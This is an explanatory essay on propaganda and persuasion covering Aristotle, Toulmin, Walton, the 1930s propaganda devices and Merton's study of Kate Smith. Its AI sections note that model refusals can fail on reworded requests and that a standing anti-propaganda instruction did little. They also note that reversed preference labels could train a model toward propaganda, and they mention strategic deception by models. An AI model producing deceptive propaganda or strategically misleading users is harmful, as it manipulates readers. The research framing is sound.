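# Classical research on persuasion and argument, and propaganda written by language models

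## Propaganda, persuasion and how language models follow instructions

Propaganda is organised communication intended to shape what people believe or do for the sender's benefit. Governments, armies, churches, companies and political movements all practise it, and scholars of rhetoric, sociology and psychology have long studied which of its methods change minds. In the 2020s propagandists gained a new tool, the large language model, which is the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It produces fluent text on almost any subject from a written instruction. Whether the old methods still work when a model applies them depends on both people and models, so studying the question requires terms from research on persuasion and on language models.

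### What counts as propaganda

The word "propaganda" comes from the Sacra Congregatio de Propaganda Fide, a Vatican body set up in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith. The word lost its neutrality through that body's work against Protestantism, and today calling a message propaganda usually means calling it dishonest. Researchers need a more neutral definition, and *Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) defines propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that serves the propagandist's purpose.

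The word "deliberate" in Jowett and O'Donnell's definition excludes bias the speaker is unaware of, which the French sociologist Jacques Ellul had counted as propaganda too. "Systematic" refers to method and organisation, such as that of a ministry or an advertising campaign. "Attempt" means that propaganda which fails is still propaganda. The end of the definition matters most, because it concerns who gains. Jowett and O'Donnell add that a self-serving motive need not be a bad one. The Voice of America, the United States government's foreign broadcaster, gave listeners behind the Iron Curtain news they badly wanted in broadcasts that also promoted American ideas.

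Propaganda, as Jowett and O'Donnell define it, does not have to contain a falsehood. When the Soviet Union boycotted the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, ABC reported the events accurately and under its own name. Jowett and O'Donnell still class the coverage as propaganda, because it seemed to them designed to stir American patriotism and to show Moscow that nobody missed its athletes. They call this "white" propaganda, which identifies its source correctly and tends to be accurate. "Black" propaganda hides or fakes its source and spreads lies, and "gray" propaganda falls somewhere between. One can dispute the example, since they infer ABC's purpose from the broadcasts. Any definition based on purpose has this difficulty, and so does any attempt to recognise propaganda from the text alone.

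### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, disinformation

Jowett and O'Donnell distinguish persuasion from propaganda by whose needs each meets. In persuasion, both the persuader and the audience expect to gain, whereas propaganda serves the propagandist and may or may not serve anyone else. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs.

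The wider sense suits research on language models better, because a model told to change someone's opinion is likely to mix honest argument with tricks. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp line between the two. In this sense, "propaganda" describes the purpose and organisation of a campaign, while the other words describe its methods.

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts theories of it into three families, each of which has trouble with ordinary cases. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason unnoticed, which excludes nagging and guilt trips because the target usually notices them. The second treats it as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief or an inappropriate emotion, which excludes plain peer pressure. The third defines it as pressure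 that falls short of coercion, which excludes quiet deception.

One lesson from that dispute is that an emotional appeal is not manipulative just because it is emotional. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, yet few people would call it manipulation. So a researcher can't tell whether a text is manipulative just by counting its emotional words.

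True statements can also deceive. In December 1953, alarmed by research that linked cigarettes to cancer, American tobacco companies agreed to counter it with other research. One of their methods was to promote genuine, independent studies that happened to suit them, which *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) calls selective sharing. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that played up favourable findings and questioned the others. If eight of ten honest studies find harm, a campaign that circulates only the other two misleads its readers without printing anything false. The paper concludes from a mathematical model of a community whose members learn from shared evidence that the industry's strategy can in principle be very effective.

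Don Fallis's *What Is Disinformation?* (2015) defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. This definition excludes honest errors, such as the *Chicago Tribune*'s "Dewey Defeats Truman" headline after the 1948 presidential election, which misled readers only by accident. It also separates disinformation from lying. Fallis imagines a man who tries to mislead the police by telling them that his friend is hiding in the cemetery, unaware that the friend really is there. The man has lied, but he has given the police correct information.

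Fallis holds that disinformation can also be true, and the two studies out of ten would be an example. By these standards, ABC's Olympic coverage was propaganda but not disinformation, and the selective campaign was both, though a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would find no errors in either.

### Three kinds of appeal

A campaign that wants a town to vote for a flood wall could appeal to reason, emotion or authority. An appeal to reason, or *logos*, persuades by argument and evidence, which may be sound or only look sound. The campaign might compare the price of the wall with the cost of the last flood. An appeal to emotion, or *pathos*, stirs feelings that affect the audience's judgement, for example by describing a family waiting on a roof for rescue. An appeal to authority relies on the standing or expertise of a source, such as a hydrologist who endorses the wall. It is related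 to *ethos*, the trustworthy character that speakers show in the speech itself, but a campaign can rely on the hydrologist's standing without showing any character of its own.

### From an instruction to a text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting them so that the model better predicts what comes next. Given any stretch of text, the trained model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeating these steps can produce a whole essay.

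The written instruction that a user supplies is called a prompt, and it is simply the beginning of the text that the model continues. If *x* stands for the prompt and *w*₁, *w*₂, … *w*ₙ for the words of the reply, then

P(reply | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, … *w*ₙ₋₁).

Each word's probability depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt shifts the odds of every word. If a user asks for a calm letter to retired homeowners about the flood wall, words about insurance and savings become more likely. A request for a rousing speech to students on the same subject produces different vocabulary, arguments and tone.

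Jones and Bergen give three reasons why models produce text that reads as persuasive when asked to persuade. The training text contains many examples of people persuading one another, developers may have rewarded persuasive replies in later training, and models have learned the general pattern of an instruction followed by text that carries it out. None of these explanations requires the model to want anything, and philosophers still disagree about whether a model can have beliefs or intentions. The deliberate purpose that makes a text propaganda can belong entirely to the person who wrote the prompt.

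Jones and Bergen do keep one distinction that resembles intention. They separate the false statements that models often produce by accident from "strategic deception", in which a system that can give true answers selectively gives misleading ones when its instructions or rewards favour them.

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, so its effects persist from one conversation to the next. In the simplest version, developers train the model on examples of the kind of reply they want. In another, people judge which of two replies is better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements by scoring replies. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

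The developer chooses what the reward model's score measures. It can be helpfulness or, in research on persuasion, how far a text is likely to move a reader's opinion. A program can also use a reward model without changing the language model's weights, by generating several drafts and sending only the one with the highest score.

Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of texts, without a reward model. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained a model to write less propaganda by pairing each propagandistic article with a plain one on the same claim and marking the plain one as preferred. Reversing the marks would train the model to write more propaganda.

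A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse much as they train other behavior, with examples and preferences, and some companies add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Because a refusal is predicted text, it is only a tendency, and a model may refuse one wording of a request but comply with another. An instruction to refuse can be even weaker than this training. When Jose and colleagues placed a standing instruction against propaganda before a user's request for it, the model wrote propaganda at about the same rate as it did without the instruction.

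Propaganda is hard for a language model to refuse because the request need not mention its purpose. A candidate's speechwriter, a health ministry and a covert foreign campaign may all ask for a moving article in favour of some policy, each for a different purpose.

### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually measure whether a text persuades by asking people how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing answers from before and after reading is not enough, because answers also change for other reasons, such as the news or being asked twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to read the persuasive text or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would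 produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the text.

Take ten invented people and the statement "The town should build the flood wall".

| Group | Agreement afterwards (0–100) | Average | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20, 40, 45, 55, 60 | 44 | 40% |
| Read the article | 30, 52, 54, 60, 64 | 52 | 80% |

The persuasive effect is 52 minus 44, or 8 points. The last column, calculated from the same answers, shows a difference of 40 percentage points because a modest shift moved people across the midpoint. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so anyone comparing two experiments has to check which one each reports. Ten people are far too few to support a conclusion, because chance in how they were assigned to groups could easily produce an 8-point gap. With a thousand people in each group and a typical spread of opinion, the margin of error would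 shrink to about 2 points either way.

Some studies report how many people agree with a claim, while others report how far opinions move on a scale. Jose and colleagues cite an experiment in which 43.5% of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, compared with 24.4% of a control group. The difference is 19.1 percentage points, but it sounds much larger when expressed as 78% more people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) describes a large British study in which conversations with chatbots moved opinions by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Because the two studies measure different things, these numbers don't show that a short article from an old model is more persuasive than a conversation with a newer one.

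Jowett and O'Donnell define an attitude as a readiness to respond to something, and behaviour as the response itself. A resident's support for the flood wall may rise from 44 to 52 without the resident going out to vote. Propagandists often care most about behaviour, which is harder to measure well. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces dropped 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops, and 75% of Iraqi defectors said that the leaflets and radio broadcasts had influenced them. Defecting is a real and risky act, but the figure comes only from soldiers who defected. Without a comparable group who saw no leaflets, nobody can tell how many would have defected anyway.

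Experiments have the opposite weakness. Simon points out that researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign outside the laboratory first has to get people's attention, which he thinks is the harder part.

Evidence about machine-written propaganda therefore has to come from several sources. Theories of argument and histories of past campaigns describe the techniques and offer some ideas about why they work, though historians cannot observe how a war would have gone without its propaganda. Researchers can analyse texts to establish what models write on request, including how often they use name-calling or appeals to fear, but this does not show whether readers believed it. Randomised experiments isolate the effect of a message or a conversation on people who agreed to take part. Investigators who expose influence operations, which are organised and usually covert campaigns to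 sway public opinion, can document what propagandists actually do with models. However, they see only the operations that someone caught, and they can count posts much more easily than they can measure changes in opinion. Tests of countermeasures can show whether a defence works against the models and techniques that researchers tried it on, but propagandists can switch to others.

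## Reason, emotion and authority in rhetoric and argumentation theory

Theories of persuasion usually start from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which grew out of lectures he gave in the fourth century BC. He defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. A skilled speaker can therefore fail to persuade, just as a good doctor can treat a patient well and still not cure him. Aristotle also accepted that the skill works for either side of a question. He wrote that someone who used it unjustly might do great harm, but that people can also misuse strength, wealth and generalship.

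Aristotle recognised three proofs, or means of persuasion, that speakers create themselves: *logos*, *pathos* and *ethos*. According to the introduction to *On Rhetoric*, a modern translation, rhetoricians now use these words somewhat more broadly than he did. The difference matters most for *ethos*.

### Arguments built on what listeners already believe

Arguments in speeches take two forms, and Aristotle calls the deductive one an enthymeme. The speaker starts from something the audience already accepts and shows that a further conclusion follows from it. In one of his examples, a speaker argues that if war caused the city's troubles, peace will put them right.

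According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, the common textbook definition of an enthymeme as an argument with a missing premise comes from misreading a piece of practical advice. Aristotle advised speakers to keep arguments short and leave out what everybody knows, because he thought crowds could not follow long chains of reasoning. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because every Greek knew the prize there was a crown. A propagandist can use this advice too, since listeners are unlikely to question a premise they supplied themselves.

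Few enthymemes prove anything with certainty. A man who has a fever must be ill, but fast breathing does not prove that he has a fever, because people breathe fast for other reasons. Most evidence on public questions is of this weaker kind. Aristotle thinks jurors have to decide what is likely, and that they reason badly if they reject an accusation merely because it might be false.

The other form is the example, which argues from one case to a similar one. For instance, a speaker might say that Dionysius must be planning to become a tyrant because he is asking for a bodyguard, and Peisistratus and Theagenes both asked for bodyguards and made themselves tyrants as soon as they had them. Speakers can also invent examples, as Aesop did in his fables. Aristotle says that fables are easier to find than true parallels, but he thinks true ones are better for political speeches because the future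 mostly resembles the past. He adds that a speaker who opens with examples needs many of them, but that one good example is enough after the argument, where it works like a witness.

Aristotle also devotes a chapter to arguments that only look like enthymemes. A speaker can string together short, balanced phrases so that the last one sounds like a conclusion, or describe a crime in furious language without proving that the accused committed it. He says politicians are especially fond of treating whatever came before an event as its cause. The orator Demades, for example, blamed the policy of his rival Demosthenes for all the city's troubles because the war came after it. So *logos* covers bad arguments as well as good ones, and a text can be full of "because" and "therefore" without containing any sound inferences.

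### Emotions that depend on beliefs

Aristotle defines emotions as feelings of pain or pleasure that change people in ways that affect their judgement. A juror who likes the accused sees a small offence or none, while an angry juror sees a serious one. To arouse an emotion, a speaker needs all three of the following: what state of mind people are in when they feel it, whom they feel it towards and on what grounds. Anger, for example, is a painful desire for revenge after an undeserved slight to oneself or one's friends. People who are already ill, poor or thirsty are quick to feel it, but they still need someone to be angry with and a slight to be angry about.

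Aristotle analyses fear in the same way, as pain at the thought of some destructive or painful harm that seems close. People who believe they are safe do not feel it. People who have lost all hope do not feel it either, because fear makes people think about what they can do, and those without hope see nothing left to do. He defines pity as pain at seeing someone suffer a harm they do not deserve, of a kind we might expect to suffer ourselves.

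These definitions tie each emotion to what a person takes to be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's reconstruction of the method, the speaker picks out real aspects of the case that fit the definition and gets the audience to notice them. This suggests testing an emotional appeal by asking whether the slight happened, whether the danger is near and whether the victim did nothing to deserve the suffering, which is a better test than counting emotional words. An appeal that gets those facts right gives its audience information relevant to the decision.

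Aristotle seems to have been somewhat uneasy about appeals to emotion. In his opening chapter he complains that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, yet in the next he makes emotion one of his three proofs. Some scholars in the early twentieth century attributed the inconsistency to a second author or a clumsy editor. A more charitable reading, which the encyclopedia entry also describes, is that he was attacking ready-made emotional set pieces that had nothing to do with the case. If so, he was objecting to irrelevant appeals, and modern theorists of argument hold much the same view.

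### Character and borrowed authority

Aristotle argues that listeners trust a speaker who seems to have practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill towards them. He bases this list on the reasons people give bad advice. Some are foolish and misjudge the matter, others see the truth but are too dishonest to say it, and a few are sensible and honest but don't care enough about their listeners to tell them what would be best. He thinks there are no other causes, so an audience that sees all three qualities in a speaker has no reason to doubt the advice. He calls character almost the most effective means of persuasion, and says it matters most where certainty is impossible and opinions differ.

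The speech itself has to create this impression. A good reputation does not count as *ethos* in Aristotle's sense, because the audience knew of it before the speech began. Real virtue does not count either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that speakers need not be virtuous, and that even an outstandingly good person would have to show it in words.

Aristotle treats the authority of other people separately, under witnesses. He groups witnesses with contracts, oaths and statements made under torture, which a speaker uses but does not create. Poets could serve as witnesses, and the Athenians cited Homer in a dispute over the island of Salamis. He considers such ancient witnesses the most trustworthy because nobody can bribe them. Living witnesses include well-known people who have given an opinion on a similar matter, and people who testify about the facts and share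 the risk of punishment if the court finds their evidence false.

A resident who speaks fairly about a plan she opposes, and admits what is good in it, is building *ethos*. If she quotes an engineer, she is relying on the engineer's authority. Her listeners can judge her fairness partly from the speech, but they have to look outside it to check that authority.

Researchers who label texts categorize appeals to authority and evidence in different ways. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that uses *ethos* for references to credible sources, and *logos* sometimes for evidence and sometimes for logical reasoning. The paper's own scheme drops the Greek words and counts citations as "empirical" argument. A sentence that quotes an engineer could therefore count as *ethos*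 in one dataset and as evidence in another, so comparing their results by label alone is risky.

### The parts of an argument and its audience

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close an old stone bridge to lorries. A resident tells the council that inspectors found twelve new cracks in the two years since lorries began using the bridge as a short cut, and only one in the ten years before. She concludes that the lorries are damaging the bridge. Her argument is an ordinary enthymeme, and an outsider cannot easily tell which part of it to question.

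In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin offered a way to analyse such arguments. He thought that the logician's division into premises and conclusion was too crude to describe how people argue, and he took as his model the law court, where statements serve different purposes. He distinguished six parts of an argument, illustrated here with the resident's argument.

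| Part | What it does | In the bridge argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The lorries are damaging the bridge |
| Grounds | Give the facts offered in support | Twelve new cracks in two years, one in the ten years before |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from grounds to claim | Cracks that multiply when heavy traffic begins usually come from the traffic |
| Backing | Supports the warrant itself | Engineers' records of similar stone bridges |
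| Qualifier | Says how strong the claim is | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Names conditions in which the step fails | Unless a run of hard frosts split the stone |

Speakers usually state the claim and the grounds and leave the warrant unsaid. Once someone writes the warrant out, the council can see that the resident needs to rule out the frost, and that inspectors may have started to look more closely. Toulmin held that backing varies with the field. A lawyer backs a warrant with a statute, and an engineer backs one with measurements. The parts of his model can be hard to tell apart in a real text, because the same sentence may be read as a ground or as a warrant.

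The resident still has not shown that the council should close the bridge. She needs a second argument, with a warrant about when a town should accept longer journeys to save an old structure, and she cannot get that warrant from engineers' records.

In the same year, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published *The New Rhetoric* in French. They wanted to know how people reason about values, where proof is not available. They wrote that argument aims to win or strengthen an audience's assent, which comes in degrees. A speaker therefore has to begin from facts, values and priorities that the audience already holds. They regarded begging the question as a failure to do this, since the speaker assumes agreement the listeners never gave.

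Aristotle observed that people love to hear a speaker express as a general truth what they already believe about their own lives. A man with bad neighbours, for example, will agree with anyone who tells him that nothing is more annoying than neighbours. The orator's job is therefore to guess what the listeners believe and say it in general terms.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca added the concept of presence. By choosing what to describe, a speaker makes some considerations vivid and leaves others in the background. They illustrate this with an old Chinese story about a king who sees an ox on its way to sacrifice, takes pity on it and orders his men to use a sheep instead. He admits he did so because he could see the ox but not the sheep.

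Adapting an argument to its audience can become deception. It is reasonable to talk to parents about safety and to shopkeepers about deliveries, but telling the parents that a ban will be permanent and the hauliers that it will end in the spring is fraud. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called an argument "convincing" only if it could win the assent of a "universal audience", an imagined audience of all reasonable people. This standard is hard to apply because each speaker has to imagine that audience, but it suggests a rough check. Something is probably wrong with an argument that works on one group only as long as another group does not hear it.

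### When an appeal is reasonable

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career arguing that logic textbooks had been too harsh in listing appeals to authority, fear and pity as fallacies. In *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014), he describes argument from expert opinion as reasonable but defeasible, which means that it can justify accepting a conclusion for now but further information can defeat it. Nobody can check everything a doctor says, but he thinks patients can and should ask her questions.

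His argument scheme for expert opinion, meaning the pattern that such arguments share, has three premises. The source is an expert in some field, the source asserts a certain statement, and the statement belongs to that field. The conclusion is only that one may plausibly take the statement to be true. Six critical questions go with the scheme, and the argument lapses when someone asks one of them, until the speaker answers it:

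1. How credible is the source as an expert?
2. Is the source an expert in the field that the statement belongs to?
3. What exactly did the source say?
4. Is the source personally reliable?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Does the source have evidence for the statement?

A bad answer to one of these questions does not show that the statement is false. Walton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If it turns out to be under a red light, its appearance is no longer a reason to think so, but the object may still be red.

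An appeal to expert opinion becomes a fallacy when a speaker uses the expert's standing to stop people from asking questions. The traditional name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, means "argument from modesty". Walton notes that people give authorities too much credit and feel that it is not their place to argue. A clever speaker can exploit this by making the doubter look presumptuous. One of the most common faults in everyday politics and news is claiming that "experts" agree without naming any.

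Walton also reports a deeper objection from the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who argues that expert opinion is weak support even when all goes well, because studies have found experts to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that this is a reason to question experts closely, and that the bare form "an expert says so, therefore it is so" leaves out the argument's other premises. That is fair, but asking good questions does not tell a layperson how often experts in a given field are right. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* criticises much of the earlier work for neglecting evidence on how experts perform, and uses that evidence to rebuild the critical questions. An engineer who regularly learns whether her assessments were right probably deserves more trust than a commentator who predicts wars.

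After 56 case studies, Walton (1992) sorts emotional appeals into those that are reasonable though not conclusive, those that are weak and leave open questions, and those that are fallacious. He considers it a serious charge to call an appeal fallacious, and says that anyone who does so must support the charge with evidence from the text and its context.

*Argumentation Schemes* (2008), by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, lists critical questions for appeals to fear and distress. For an appeal to fear, the questions are whether the danger is real, how likely it is, and whether the recommended action would prevent it. For an appeal to distress, they are whether the person is really in distress, whether the action would relieve it, and whether its side effects would be too great. By these tests, a famine charity that shows a hungry child may be arguing well. A student who failed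 an exam and asks for a pass because his dog died is not arguing well, since the grade is supposed to measure what he knows. Walton's *Appeal to Pity* (SUNY Press) also distinguishes pity from sympathy and compassion, so that a critic can identify which one a speaker is appealing to.

Lists of propaganda devices, such as the famous American one from the 1930s, help readers recognise a technique, while critical questions help them decide whether a particular use of it is fair.

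### Testing the case for closing the bridge

Campaigners for the lorry ban might make all three appeals:

- **Reason:** "Twelve new cracks in two years, against one in the ten years before: the lorries are breaking our bridge."
- **Emotion:** "Forty children walk to school over that bridge every morning, an arm's length from the wheels."
- **Authority:** "Dr Lind, a structural engineer, says the bridge cannot safely carry this traffic for another five years."

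The argument from the cracks, like Demades's complaint about the war, treats what came first as the cause. It is much stronger than his if the cracks lie where the wheels pass and similar bridges without lorries were undamaged after the same winters. Without such evidence, it is a reasonable ground for an inspection but a weak one for a ban.

The line about the children appeals to fear, and to something like pity. It is relevant to the decision because the council has to weigh pedestrian safety. Councillors should ask how wide the pavement is, whether there have been accidents or near misses, and where the lorries would go instead. If the diversion runs past another school, the same feeling counts against the ban. The appeal would be fallacious if the lorries crossed only at night, because the children would then be in no danger from them.

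The six critical questions apply to Dr Lind as follows.

| Question | What the council should find out |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Has she assessed bridges for a living, or does she only have the degree? |
| Field | Does she know old stone arches, or mainly steel towers? |
| Opinion | Did she write "cannot safely carry", or "may need strengthening within five years"? |
| Trustworthiness | Did a railway company that competes with the lorries pay for her report? |
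| Consistency | Does the county's own bridge inspector agree with her? |
| Backup evidence | Did she measure how the arch moves under load, or look at photographs? |

If the railway company did pay Dr Lind, that weakens the argument but doesn't show that the bridge is safe, so the council would be wise to commission a second report. Even perfect answers would cover only the engineering. The town must decide whether to lengthen every delivery by twenty minutes, and Dr Lind's expertise gives her no more say in that than anyone else.

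Now suppose that a campaigner invented Dr Lind to give the leaflet an expert. The same wording would still fit Walton's scheme, and it would even avoid the common fault of citing unnamed experts. Anyone who can invent Dr Lind can also invent her employer, her measurements and a colleague who agrees with her, so asking the campaigner the six questions may only produce more inventions. The questions help when somebody looks for the answers outside the text, in the professional register or from the county inspector.

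An invented figure causes a similar problem in Toulmin's model. If nobody counted the cracks, the argument has no grounds, even if its warrant and backing are sound. The argument's form doesn't show this, and the exact number makes it look as though someone counted.

The leaflet is deceptive even if the bridge is about to fall down. Its readers would be right about the danger, but they would falsely believe that the warning was based on a qualified person's examination of the arch. That belief would make them less likely to ask for an inspection, because they would think an engineer had already looked.

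### Whether a machine can have ethos

A language model could have given the leaflet a fair-minded, neighbourly voice as easily as an expert. Rhetoricians disagree about whether such a voice amounts to *ethos*. In *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, Martin Hinton (2025) argues that it can, and that the study of rhetoric has to include speakers that are not people.

The case against him starts from what communication is. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that people communicate by sharing common ground, having intentions and modelling each other's minds, and that a language model produces text without doing any of this. On that view, a model has no character to show, and readers who sense goodwill in its text are mistaken. The rhetorician Carolyn Miller had earlier argued similarly, about people who address machines, that a performance needs two parties who credit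 each other with agency, and that people were unwilling to credit a machine with it.

Hinton answers that Bender and her co-authors assert their definition without arguing for it. If communication means something that happens between humans, machines are excluded by definition alone. He also points to people who chat with a program and believe it is a person. Their experience is no different from communication, and a theory of rhetoric should be able to explain how it affects them. Miller made her point in 2007, when few people had much practice talking to machines.

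Hinton's best argument comes from the *Rhetoric*. If speakers create *ethos* through the speech and need not possess the virtues they display, then all *ethos* is artificial, and being artificial does not disqualify a machine from having it. Hinton also cites a review of 23 studies, which found that people's trust in AI systems depends on, among other things, perceived expertise, honesty, integrity and benevolence. These qualities are close to those on Aristotle's list. Most of the studies relied on questionnaires, though, and did not observe whom or what people trusted when something was at stake.

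Henrik Skaug Sætra agrees that machines can have *ethos* but gives more weight to reputation, including that of the company that built the system. Hinton thinks reputation matters less with use, much as a carmaker's name means little to someone who has driven the car for years. When Google's Bard chatbot made an error about a space telescope at its launch in 2023, its parent company's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. Yet lawyers went on filing documents that cited court cases chatbots had made up. Hinton suggests that users find the machine credible while they are talking to it, whatever they have read about it. That may be right, but lawyers might also use a tool they don't much trust because it saves time.

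Hinton thinks a machine can match people in access to facts and can earn trust by being right over time. But a program is not a moral agent, so it can display virtue and goodwill only by imitation, and he calls such displays "parasitic" on what people have learned about one another. A listener can learn something about a person's life from a warm voice or a regional accent, while a machine's accent reflects a choice by its makers or its user. He calls the people behind the machine, with their values and intentions, the "zero persona". He regards simulated emotion as essentially a deceit when its purpose is to win trust.

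The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether readers respond to a machine's text as they would to a trustworthy person. Answering that takes experiments, and Hinton is surely right that nobody can settle it by definition. The other question, whether readers should respond that way, is harder. For Aristotle, displays of wisdom, virtue and goodwill matter because they seem to rule out the usual causes of bad advice. A model can produce the same friendly paragraph for an honest campaigner or a dishonest one, so the friendliness is very little evidence of whether the person who gave the instruction wishes the reader well.

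Persuasive speeches were already ghostwritten in classical Athens, where people who went to court could buy them. The speechwriter Lysias was known for fitting his words to each client's character. But the client normally had to deliver the speech himself, in front of jurors who could watch him, and he faced the penalty if he lost. When a language model writes an unsigned article, nobody has to present it in person or face a penalty if it fails to persuade.

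## Sociologists' studies of wartime and mass-media propaganda

Rhetoricians and theorists of argument mostly study what a speaker says and how an audience ought to judge it. After the First World War, social scientists began to study propaganda as something that organisations do to whole populations. They read governments' documents, interviewed radio listeners and questioned prisoners of war. Their earliest work dealt mainly with words and symbols, but by the 1940s many thought a listener's friends, comrades and existing loyalties mattered at least as much.

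### Lasswell and the seven devices

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell wrote his doctoral dissertation on the propaganda of both sides in the First World War and published it as *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (Lasswell, 1927). He defined propaganda as "the control of opinion by significant symbols", and he counted stories, rumours, reports and pictures among its means. He sorted wartime campaigns by whether they aimed to stir up hatred of the enemy, keep allies friendly, win over neutral countries or demoralise the other side. Governments presented the war as self-defence against an aggressor and used atrocity stories to keep the public angry.

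Lasswell thought that a propagandist's success depended on both symbols and how anxious or discontented the public already was. His documents were good evidence of what governments printed and what they hoped to achieve, but he could not learn from them how many readers believed the propaganda.

In 1937 a group of American scholars and educators founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to teach the public to recognise propaganda. Two years later Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee edited its best-known book, *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, which applied seven propaganda devices to the radio speeches of Father Charles Coughlin. Coughlin was a Catholic priest near Detroit with a national audience, and by then his broadcasts were openly antisemitic. The Lees reprinted his speeches with symbols, such as a turned-down thumb for name-calling, to show readers where he used each device.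 *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) describes a modern list of eighteen techniques that builds on the Institute's work.

| Device | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | Gives an idea a bad label so that people reject it without looking at the evidence | Calling opponents "the drowning party" |
| Glittering generality | Attaches a word that everyone approves of | "A vote for the wall is a vote for freedom" |
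| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of a respected institution or symbol | Printing the parish church on the leaflet |
| Testimonial | Has an admired or hated person give an opinion | A footballer praises the wall |
| Plain folks | Presents the speaker as an ordinary person | The mayor fills sandbags for the cameras |
| Card-stacking | Selects facts or falsehoods to make one side look as good or bad as possible | Listing every flood since 1900 and leaving out the cost of the wall |
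| Bandwagon | Suggests that everyone else already agrees | "Our whole street is voting yes" |

Honest campaigners also use most of these devices. Marking them in a speech doesn't show which passages persuaded listeners, or whether any did, so researchers had to talk to the audience to find out.

### Kate Smith's war-bond broadcast

On 21 September 1943 the American singer Kate Smith took part in a 17-hour marathon on CBS radio, repeatedly asking listeners to buy war bonds, which were loans from the public to the government. Listeners pledged $39 million. Columbia University's Office of Radio Research polled about 1,000 New Yorkers about radio's role in the bond drives and interviewed 100 people at length about Smith. The sociologist Robert Merton used this material for his book *Mass Persuasion* (1946).

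*Time* magazine reported some of the answers during the war. One man had listened in a saloon where customers bet on how long Smith could keep going. A woman had stayed at home all day except to go shopping, when her sister listened in her place so she could tell her what she had missed. Another listener telephoned in a pledge because she could not stand any more and wanted to go to bed. Repetition contributed more to that pledge than any argument for war bonds did. Other listeners, usually better educated, resented Smith's emotional approach.

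Merton asked why her admirers talked so much about her honesty. In his chapter on this question, published in Catalan as *El context social i cultural de la persuasió de massa* (Merton, 2013), he notes that they often contrasted her with the lies and hypocrisy they met every day. They felt that advertisers, salesmen and politicians were constantly trying to manipulate them. One woman said that many people at her work put on a basically false show of friendliness and frankness when they did business.

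Merton called this false friendliness "pseudo-*Gemeinschaft*". *Gemeinschaft* is the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies's word for a community held together by shared values. In pseudo-*Gemeinschaft*, someone pretends to care about another person to manipulate them better. Merton thought that people who met it everywhere longed for someone they could believe in. He supported this with *Black Metropolis*, a study of Black Chicago by St. Clair Drake and Horace Cayton. Swindlers there often claimed to be working for "the race", and residents stressed honesty when they described a genuine leader.

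Because real and feigned concern are hard to tell apart, Smith's admirers looked for evidence in what she did. Merton calls this "propaganda of the deed". By spending a whole day at the microphone, Smith seemed to be making a sacrifice of her own. But most of the trust predated the broadcast. Listeners already saw her as patriotic, charitable, homely and unglamorous. Sixteen of the 100 described her, unprompted, as a mother figure, although most of her audience knew she was unmarried. Aristotle left a speaker's prior reputation out of *ethos*, but Smith's evidently did a lot to help her persuade listeners that day.

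None of this shows that Smith was insincere, but fear of manipulation had made these listeners more eager to trust a performer most of them knew only from the media. That is a problem for anyone who relies on a sense of sincerity. One admirer said she would feel terrible if Smith turned out to be a liar, which suggests that she had little wish to check.

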